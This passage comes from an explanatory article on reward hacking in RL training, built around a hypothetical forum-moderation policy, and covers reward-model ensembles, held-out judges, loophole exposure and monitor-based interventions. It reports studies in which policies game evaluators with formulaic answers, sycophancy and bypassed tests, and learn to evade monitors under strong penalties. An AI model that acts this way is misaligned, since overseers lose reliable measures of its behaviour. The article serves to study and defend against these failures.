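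A penalty for disagreement also ranks warnings first, but only if $w$ is above about 4.9. The detectors' scores for milder wording differ by 0.30, but the variance is just 0.0225 because harm scores lie between 0 and 1. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.5, but their reward models' scores have no fixed limits. Here, that weight would only lower the reward for milder wording from 0.75 to 0.74. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried subtracting the standard deviation instead. With two detectors, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the lower of the two rewards, so this method gives the same result as taking the worst case.

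The rules differ in how many detectors have to detect the harm. Suppose each member of an ensemble of five scores like either the first or the second detector. The worst-case rule favours warnings if at least one member scores like the second, the median if at least three do, and the mean only if all five do.

None of these rules works if every detector has the same blind spot. If the second detector gives milder wording a score of 0.12, the worst-case reward is 0.88 for milder wording and 0.63 for a warning. The disagreement penalty fails at any weight because the detectors now differ by 0.02 on both actions, so it lowers the reward for both equally.

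Taking the worst case also requires scores on a common scale. Suppose the first detector scored everything 0.35 higher. Its ranking of the actions wouldn't change, but its harm scores would now be higher than the second detector's for all four. The worst case would then always be the first detector's score, which would favour milder wording again. Eisenstein and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because a reward model trained on comparisons can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a given prompt. They changed the training to pull the scores for each pair towards zero. Detectors trained on individually labelled texts don't have this problem, but an operator should still compare their scores on the same labelled conversations before combining them.

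### What happened in training

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They started from one pretrained model and trained five reward models on the same data. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

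In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model's by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation, but taking the worst case or using the penalised rule didn't.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and penalised rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which considerably limited its performance.

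With noisy labels, the five models' scores diverged as PPO went on. Their variance rose about 2.5-fold under the mean, but only about 20 percent under the penalised rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

These conditions favoured an ensemble, because five models don't all learn the same mistake from labels flipped at random. They do when annotators all misread a reclaimed slur.

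Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and varied their reward models through both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed and sample of text, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Their scores differed much more on the outputs of a policy trained on one of them, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs.

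In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, outputs chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's outputs in 90 percent of comparisons. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3 percent for the average single model. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also over-optimised the least with PPO.

Varying the pretraining seed probably helps more than varying only the fine-tuning seed because how a reward model scores unfamiliar text depends heavily on what it learned before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representations, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way. In the experiments, the outputs that one reward model scored highest also got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining, and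 using larger models didn't close this gap.

Some tricks worked on every member of the ensemble. After training on the ensemble, about half of the responses from chatbots trained to be helpful were lists, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can signal uncertainty about borderline cases but often fail to do so far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A thread in which every user has accepted milder wording could be that far from the training data.

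The studies disagree about which rule is best. Coste and colleagues favoured the two cautious rules, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found the worst case inferior overall and the mean best or nearly best. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used PPO to train policies on ensembles of four reward models that differed by seed, and compared each policy with one trained on their own reward model. The policy trained on the mean came closest to matching theirs, losing 22.0 percent of comparisons and winning 17.6 percent. The policy trained on the worst case lost 28.3 percent and won 11.5 percent. The random label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiment may explain part of the difference, because it leads individual models to make more errors that the others don't share, which a cautious rule can catch.

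### Errors that survive averaging

Suppose that the errors of $k$ detectors all have variance $s^2$ and that any two of them have correlation $c$. The variance of the mean error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\,c\,s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, averaging five detectors reduces the variance to a fifth of one detector's variance, $s^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to $0.6s^2$, and adding more detectors cannot bring it below $0.5s^2$. Dividing $s^2$ by the variance of the average gives the number of independent detectors that would do equally well. For $k$ detectors with correlation $c$, this number is $k/(1+(k-1)c)$, or about 1.7 for the five correlated detectors above.

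Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the errors of nine language models from seven model families are. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The first five supplied 90 percent of that. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets.

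All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Over half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of all items, so the judges shared a bias towards that label. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

Kohli also found that the majority vote was barely better than the best single judge on one dataset (72.0 percent against 71.8) and worse on the other two. An operator who averages a good detector with several weaker ones could therefore get a worse reward than from the good detector alone. Kohli's evaluation involved no training and used a task other than harm detection. Some of the shared errors may also reflect items on which people disagreed.

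*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect averaging to help. It shows that gains from training on a proxy carry over to the gold reward when the two rewards are close on average under the starting policy, and it derives how fast an ensemble average closes the gap between them. But averaging only removes errors that differ between detectors. If the detectors share a blind spot, the average score there will stay too low even as more of them are added.

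Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what an ensemble can reveal about its own errors. In a simple version of their model, each of $k$ judges' errors is a shared part $u$ plus an independent part $v_i$ of its own. If the judges' own parts are equally variable, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(u) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v_i)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(v_i).$$

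Error that the detectors share raises the risk of a wrong score but doesn't increase their disagreement, so they can agree closely and still be badly wrong. If their errors are independent, their mean score can be reliable even when they disagree a lot.

They prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect the part of the error that the judges share. Suppose both forum detectors give a polite thread about 0.10. The thread may be harmless, or it may contain contempt that both detectors underrate by the same amount. The scores are the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as the judgment of a person who reads the thread, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

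Stronger optimisation can also cancel the benefit of an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n sampling in which the ensemble's mean score picks the winner from $K$ responses. Leaving aside errors that affect all $K$ responses equally, they show that the winner's score exceeds its real quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,V\log K},$$

where $V$ reflects the spread of the mean error. This assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If five detectors with a correlation of 0.5 reduce $V$ to 0.6 of its former value, the limit falls by 23 percent. Choosing among about 320 responses instead of 32 brings it back to where it was.

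In a test with real judges, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality by 33 percent for one text generator and 46 percent for another, but it reduced the winner's shortfall from the best available response by only 10 and 16 percent. Ensembles may therefore improve the accuracy of the reported score more than the quality of the chosen response. The test used another language model as the quality standard, and any errors it made would look like errors shared by all the judges, so the figure of 1.5 may be too low.

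A second test used mathematics problems with known answers and five judges. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of 120 problems, while the worst case and the penalised rule each gave 13. This difference is too small to show which rule is better. The generator solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to select. Both tests selected among finished responses, so neither shows what PPO would do with the same judges.

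### Four evaluators and a falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble under prolonged training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve school math problems with CISPO, a variant of GRPO. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" At first, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as with a reward based on the true answers.

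With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The model's solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or calling it the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The model had found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

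This average was stricter than an ordinary one because it used logarithms. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.31. The model still found answers that earned a high reward. However, at least two of the four evaluators were poor choices. One was the model itself, which had already learned to fool itself. Another was a frozen model, and accuracy had also declined in an earlier run that used it alone. The experiment didn't include the worst-case rule.

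Giving the evaluator the true answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10 percent of them and fell only slightly with 1 percent. The model didn't see these answers when it wrote its solutions, so it couldn't limit its tricks to the other problems.

A forum operator could imitate this by having people score a random share of threads for the reward, but 1 percent would probably not be enough. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a wrong answer that the evaluator gives a one-in-a-thousand chance earns −6.9, compared with 0 for full acceptance. A few such penalties can outweigh many small gains, but the forum reward is bounded. Milder wording earns 0.90 from the first detector and 0.55 from an accurate human, while warnings earn 0.63 and 0.68. People would therefore have to score more than two-thirds of the threads before warnings had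 the higher average reward. The operator could instead give the human scores much more weight, at the risk of amplifying the raters' errors. People also disagree far more about what counts as harm than about arithmetic.

### Finding detectors that fail differently

The easiest way to get a second detector is to change the random seed, but on this evidence it is also one of the least useful. Separate pretraining helps more, though Kohli's results with nine judges show that even models from different companies can make very similar mistakes.

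Detectors can also differ in their training data and in who labelled it. Even detectors from different companies may have learned from related sources, because language models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard, and Perspective's ratings have helped to label other datasets. A detector trained on labels from members of a targeted community might correct errors that several general-purpose detectors share about reclaimed slurs, although the members may disagree.

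Detectors probably differ most when they use different types of signal. When the policy suggests milder wording, all text classifiers score the same polite sentences. Whether the two users block each other during the following week doesn't depend directly on how politely they wrote. User reports would be a weaker choice, because politer wording may reduce them too. Behavioural signals have their own errors, since people also block each other over harmless disagreements. Nobody seems to have tested a mixture of text classifiers and behavioural signals as the reward for a moderation policy.

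An operator can measure how much a candidate detector would add by having people carefully label a sample of conversations, subtracting their labels from each detector's scores, and calculating the correlation between the detectors' errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Two judges with a correlation of 0.16 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to 1.25.

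The sample must again include threads that followed each action, because two detectors could have nearly unrelated errors on ordinary threads and still both miss polite hostility. The operator also has to count directly how often all the detectors fail on the same thread. Afrin and Shihab cite a result by Chen that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together.

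*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against every possible proxy reward that correlates well enough with the true reward, rather than protecting only against the errors of a few existing detectors. In principle, this covers blind spots that all available detectors share. The operator must still decide how strong the correlation has to be. A set of proxies that is too narrow may leave out the true reward, while one that is too wide may make the policy too cautious to do much.

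### False alarms and computing time

Coste and colleagues describe the worst case as highly conservative, but they didn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in moderation. Suppose each of five detectors gives a high score to 5 percent of harmless threads. If their errors are independent, at least one of them does so in

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23 \text{ percent}$$

of harmless threads. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 5 percent. The differences that let an ensemble cover blind spots therefore also add to its false alarms under the worst-case rule.

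False alarms can lead to over-blocking even with a penalty for lost speech. For example, a heated but legitimate argument about a school closure might have a real harm of 0.10, which the first detector scores correctly but the second scores as 0.70. Locking the thread would again earn 0.38. Leaving it alone earns more than that under the mean reward (0.60) but less under the worst-case reward (0.30), so only the worst-case reward favors locking the thread.

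With these two detectors, no single weight on the disagreement penalty gets both threads right. The penalty wrongly favours locking the school thread once $w$ exceeds about 2.4, but $w$ must be at least 4.9 for it to favour a warning over milder wording in the street thread. The operator would have to improve one of the detectors or add a third. These figures are invented, but an operator could run the same comparison on labelled threads before training.

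Worst-case scoring still works when one detector misses harm, as long as another catches it. But one detector that flags too much can determine the reward. One commercial service in the audits described earlier wrongly flagged almost all the harmless texts about Jewish people. If a worst-case ensemble included a service with that fault, the policy could learn to shut down ordinary conversations about Jewish people, even if every other detector scored them as harmless.

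Ensembles also take more computation. Fu and Xue found that a four-model ensemble took 4.04 times as long as a single reward model to compute scores, and about four hours to train instead of one. In moderation, most of the extra computation happens during training, because a finished policy can choose actions without computing a reward. Coste and colleagues saw little gain beyond four or five models, so very large ensembles are hard to justify. Separate pretraining is the most computationally demanding way to get variety, but an operator can avoid it by using existing detectors.

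Some alternatives need less compute than an ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Fu and Xue train one model with several internal components, called experts, then merge them by averaging their weights. Training takes about two hours, and the merged model scores text as fast as an ordinary one. In their PPO runs on one base model, it generally reached higher gold scores than the four-model ensembles, although those scores still fell after their peak. The merged model returns only one score, so an operator can't see where its parts disagreed or apply the worst-case rule to them.

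## Checks the policy is not trained on

To stop training before real results decline, an operator needs to check the policy with a held-out judge, meaning a detector, model or human panel that supplies none of the training reward. No known study has run such a check on a moderation policy trained with PPO. Researchers have tried these checks on language models trained by reinforcement learning, which shows how the checks behave but not how often a moderation policy would fail them.

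### Scoring the same checkpoints twice

The basic test uses checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. The operator runs each checkpoint on threads kept out of training and scores the results with both the training detector and the held-out judge. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving. If the detector's score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the detector.

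Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rubric Dropout*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a chatbot, to answer medical questions. A small judge model set the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Every 20 training steps, the small judge and a stronger model from another developer both graded answers to 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much per token, so using it for every training answer wasn't practical.

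The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

A gap of 29 points could simply mean that one judge is more lenient. Suppose the real quality of checkpoint $t$ is $Q_t$, the detector always adds an error $b_D$, and the judge always adds an error $b_J$. The gap is then

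$$(Q_t + b_D) - (Q_t + b_J) = b_D - b_J,$$

which stays the same throughout training. If the gap changes, at least one of the errors must have changed. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the size of the gap, only its movement.

This reasoning holds only if both scores respond equally to real improvement. If the judge's score moves half as far as the detector's, the gap will also widen when the policy really improves. Unequal responses are a much weaker explanation when the judge's score falls while the detector's rises.

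The test also can't show which judge's errors changed. A stronger judge that became harsher as the answers changed could produce the same curves, so Yang and colleagues examined the answers. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The judges also disagreed mostly in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge alone accepted 41.5 percent of the criteria, while the stronger judge alone accepted 2.5 percent.

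For moderation, the judge also has to measure the right thing. The table shows the first forum run again, in which the policy learned to lock every thread, and adds a held-out judge that measures real harm perfectly but ignores lost speech.

| Updates | Training detector, 1 − h | Held-out judge of harm, 1 − H | True value, 1 − H − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
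| 21 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 26 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The two detectors diverge while the policy is suggesting milder wording and agree again once it locks every thread. An operator who checked only the final policy would see them agree perfectly, even though that policy is the worst of the run. Either the judge has to measure how much speech is lost as well, or the operator has to check it separately.

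### Gains that a second check did not confirm

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their reward model of the same name with two earlier ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. All three are for computer-use agents, models that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and clicking. Each reward model judges from the record of an attempt whether the agent completed its task. During 75 steps of GRPO training, Wan and colleagues also scored the same attempts with the benchmark's own rule-based tests as an independent check.

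The table gives changes in percentage points for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three kinds of software. The gap is the reward model's pass rate minus the pass rate under the rules.

| Reward model | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise under the rules | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
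| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules before training but far more lenient by the end, so comparing them only before training would have made CUAJudge look like the cautious choice.

OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agents also improved little. They succeeded on 25.6 percent of separate test tasks, compared with 31.6 percent for agents trained with SeekJudge and 25.1 percent for those trained with CUAJudge. A reward that isn't gamed can still train agents poorly, so an operator should check both the confirmed and unconfirmed rises. The difference between 4.2 and 2.9 is too small to rank SeekJudge and OS-Themis, since training success typically varied by about 2 points between repeated runs.

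A success that the rules don't confirm may still be real, because the rules make mistakes too. On another benchmark, Wan and colleagues compared rule-based verdicts on about 1,000 attempts with those of a different model-based judge and found 71 disagreements. A person who rechecked these without knowing which verdict came from which method agreed with the model in 48 cases and with the rules in 23. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore be real successes that the rules missed.

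### Predicting which loophole comes first

A held-out judge detects a problem after training has produced it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict the problem beforehand. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, with another model's verdicts as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

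For each of 14 patterns of this kind, they measured how often the starting policy produced the pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, 256, $p$ is the rate at which the policy produces the pattern, and $f$ is the rate at which the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

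The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which pattern the policy would exploit first. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

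A judge's accuracy on the starting policy's own answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was 93.3 percent accurate, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs because it accepted the worthless patterns less often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When honest attempts usually fail, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar result in programming. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent on easier ones. A forum operator might therefore look first for reward hacking in vicious threads, where honest interventions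 rarely lower the score.

The same arithmetic applies to the forum policy. Suppose it suggests milder wording in 1 percent of threads at the start of training, and the detector scores the result as harmless 80 percent of the time although the hostility remains. In a batch of 256 threads, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2. Suppose the policy also proposes private messages in 0.1 percent of threads, and this always lowers the score. The exposure for private messages is about 0.26. The policy will therefore probably exploit milder wording first, although private messages lower the score more reliably.

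Exposure may be more useful for moderation than for text generation. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, so they had to add the patterns during earlier fine-tuning to see any effect. A moderation policy has only a handful of actions and may well take each of them in 1 percent of threads without that added fine-tuning.

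The method covers only patterns that someone has already thought to test, and it predicts only which one the policy will exploit first. In several runs, another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. The experiment used only one small policy and one kind of task.

### How independent a held-out judge is

A held-out judge can share the training detector's mistakes, for the same reasons that members of an ensemble can share each other's. Suppose the training detector understates the harm in politely hostile threads by 0.35 and the held-out judge understates it by 0.26. As the policy moves towards milder wording, the two scores separate by only 0.09, which is about a quarter of the training detector's error. A gap between the scores is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than the absence of a gap is evidence against it.

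Wong and colleagues found that training a policy against one judge can also make other judges less accurate on its outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests it could bypass, while a language-model judge penalised outputs that looked like reward hacking. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which had supplied no reward, fell by 34, 33 and 30 percent on the same outputs. Wong and colleagues think stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced these losses.

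Qwen's experiment with the hybrid reward shows how much the choice of judge can affect the measured safety rate. With the trained chatbot's thinking mode off, WildGuard rated 98.1 percent of its responses safe, but Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, rated only 86.5 percent safe. At least 11.6 percent of the responses must therefore have passed WildGuard and failed Qwen3-235B, and people should read those first.

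This result might be surprising, because Qwen developed the stricter judge as well as the training detector and the chatbot. A shared developer is a reason to suspect shared errors, but it doesn't determine which judge will be more lenient.

Guo and colleagues trained the chatbot monitor TrajSafe using scores from one guard model, HarmAug-Guard, and tested it with another, WildGuard. It is unclear from the main text of their paper whether the two guards learned from the same data or labels. If they did, the steep fall in harmful conversations could partly reflect mistakes both guards make.

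TrajSafe was also tested on scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark unrelated to its training data, with conversation plans written by a different language model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the chatbot, the share of harmful conversations fell from 73.08 to 15.38 percent. This makes it less likely that TrajSafe had only learned to handle familiar scenarios, but new scenarios can't reveal an error that the two guards share.

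Before adding a judge as a check, the operator should count how many of the training detector's misses the judge catches, as with a new member of an ensemble. A judge that catches 10 of 100 misses adds very little, even if it is 95 percent accurate overall. The sample should include misses from late in training, when the policy may be producing failures that were rare at the start.

### How repeated use wears a judge out

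A held-out judge supplies no reward, but the operator still uses its scores to make choices. Suppose a team trains with four penalty strengths, saves five checkpoints from each run, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score out of the 20. Even if all 20 are equally good, chance will raise some of their scores, and the team will keep the checkpoint whose score it raised most.

If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by about $1.87\sigma$ on average. The average excess is $1.16\sigma$ with five candidates and $2.51\sigma$ with 100.

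For example, suppose the judge assesses each checkpoint on 400 separate threads, and every checkpoint really handles 70 percent of threads well. The standard deviation of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.023,$$

so the best of the 20 will appear to handle about 74.3 percent well. A team that started from one of these checkpoints could report an improvement of 4 points when nothing had improved.

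Scoring every checkpoint on the same threads reduces the inflation because part of the luck then affects all the scores equally. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's advantage from luck falls from $1.87\sigma$ to about $1.32\sigma$. Rescoring the winner on fresh threads removes the inflation, provided the team doesn't then choose again.

Testing on new threads doesn't correct the judge's consistent errors. If the judge underrates polite hostility, it will favour the checkpoints that produce the most of it, on new threads too. Many rounds of selection then act like slow training on the judge. A team can use one judge to compare checkpoints and keep another for a single final evaluation, but the second must be independent of the first.

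### Checks with people and outcomes

People can judge things that a detector can't, such as whether a polite exchange contains a threat that only makes sense given last month's quarrel. In a blind review, the reviewers don't know the detector's score or which policy handled the thread. Hiding the policy's actions is harder, since a lock is visible in the thread and a warning may be quoted in a reply. Some reviewers could judge the harm from the users' messages alone, while others judge whether the action was justified.

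Reading only the threads on which two detectors disagree saves time but misses every error they share. The sample should also include threads that both scored as harmless. If 1 percent of such threads contain serious harassment, a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

Human verdicts are also imperfect. In Wan and colleagues' work on computer-use agents, an independent expert judged 278 recorded attempts blind and agreed with the carefully checked final labels on 80.9 percent of them. People disagree about harm too, so moderation reviews need several readers per thread and a record of how often they differ.

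Appeals and user reports are cheaper checks. Appeals can reveal over-blocking because people appeal when a platform has acted against them, and user reports can reveal missed harm because people report content that the platform has left up.

Appeals and reversals miss many of the policy's failures. Suppose the forum policy locks 1,000 threads, users appeal 40 of the locks, and the operator reverses 20. At least 20 locks were wrong, but there could be hundreds, because most residents who wanted to comment won't appeal and some will never know they were shut out. If the policy then switches to suggesting milder wording, appeals will drop to almost nothing even though the hostility remains.

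None of these checks can show what would have happened without the policy. To estimate that, an operator needs a comparison group, such as a randomly chosen share of threads in which the policy takes no action. The operator should compare the groups on an outcome the detector doesn't compute, such as whether the target of an insult leaves the forum within a month.

Such experiments need many participants. Suppose 10 percent of targets leave without intervention and 8 percent leave with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the operator needs about 3,200 people in each group. A small forum might never have that many. People also take part in many threads, so a user warned in one thread may behave differently in an untreated one. Assigning whole communities to the policy or the comparison group reduces this problem but requires more communities.

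When it isn't acceptable to leave harmful comments alone for comparison, an operator can sometimes use an existing threshold for automatic action. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above such a threshold with those just below it. Comments with such close scores should be similar, so later differences mostly reflect what the platform did. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even among other participants. Hiding a comment had small effects that weren't statistically significant.

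This design solves the problem of comparison, but the study counted only comments that Facebook later hid or deleted as rule-breaking, so it would have missed any abuse that users had learned to disguise. The results also apply only to comments near the threshold, which are probably the least clear cases.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no threshold, but its randomness can serve the same purpose. If the operator records the probability of every action at each decision, they can compare threads that got a warning with similar threads that, by chance alone, didn't. This stops working when training has pushed one action's probability close to 1, as in the forum run, because almost no similar threads get a different action.

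An experiment on people also has to count those who decline the intervention. Suppose the forum offers a conversation with a chatbot to half of the users who post toxic comments. Only 20 percent of them accept, and of these, 10 percent post another toxic comment within a month. Among those who decline, 40 percent do. The chatbot appears to have prevented a lot of abuse. But the rate for everyone who got the offer is

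$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 34 \text{ percent}.$$

If 34 percent of the users who got no offer also post another toxic comment, the offer had no effect, and the people who accepted it were already more willing to change. A fair test compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

### When a check fails

The first step is to stop training, preferably under a rule the team wrote before the run. Judges' scores are noisy, so one bad result isn't enough reason to stop. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only when its rate had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. A moderation team could apply a similar rule to the gap between the detector and the held-out judge, with a threshold based on how much that gap normally varies.

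The operator can then roll back to a checkpoint from before the scores separated. With PPO, the operator should also roll back the value function, because later versions will have learned to predict the inflated rewards. Rolling back restores the policy but does not fix the reward, so a policy retrained from that checkpoint is likely to learn to exploit the same error.

Blocking one exploit may not delay reward hacking for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs while automatically rejecting the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

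A more thorough repair is to have people label the threads that exposed the failure and retrain the detector on them. The new training set should also include harmless threads with similar wording, or the detector may learn to flag politeness. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of repair with using a separate check during training. They trained chatbots with PPO and measured sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

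| Training | Sycophancy rate (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| PPO with the original reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 |
| PPO with the check reducing suspect rewards | 36.4 | 78.6 |

Retraining removed most of the increase in sycophancy but lost some of the gain in helpfulness. The check, a classifier trained to tell good responses from ones that exploited the reward model, did better on both measures. It scaled down the reward for responses that looked exploitative. These results suggest an operator shouldn't rely on one round of retraining to fix a blind spot. However, they come from text generators with known failures, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for a moderation policy.

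An operator can also make the next run's reward harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, aims to do this by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing extra on steps that omit that criterion. All answers to the same prompt face the same criteria within a step, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on the medical benchmark and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on the science benchmark.

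Dropout, which leaves some criteria out of the reward during training, slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping closely related criteria together worked somewhat better, because a near-copy of a missing criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. Almost all of these results come from single training runs. To use dropout, a forum would need several criteria, such as separate scores for insults, threats, contempt and repeated unwanted contact, rather than a single harm score.

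The last option is to use the held-out judge's verdicts in training, either as a penalty or for screening. A penalty lowers the reward whenever the judge flags an outcome. Screening removes flagged outcomes from the training data, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for them.

Wong and colleagues compared the two using two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations) and a language model that reads the policy's output. With the probe, screening kept the policy from learning to change its activations in ways that hid reward hacking, although some runs still exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start. With the language model, screening brought no benefit. A detector that reads forum threads is more like the language model than the probe, so the advantage of screening may not carry over to moderation.

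Weak or rare penalties failed to stop the reward hacking. Strong penalties suppressed it more often, but they also increased the policy's incentive to learn to evade the monitor. The pattern of a monitor's errors also mattered. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random mistakes, did as well as or better than real monitors with similar or higher accuracy.

Once a judge is used in training, it can no longer serve as an independent check. Its score will tend to rise for the same reason the original detector's did, and Wong and colleagues' results suggest that similar judges may also become less reliable. Before the next run, the operator needs either another judge that has not been used in training or people to read a new random sample of threads.
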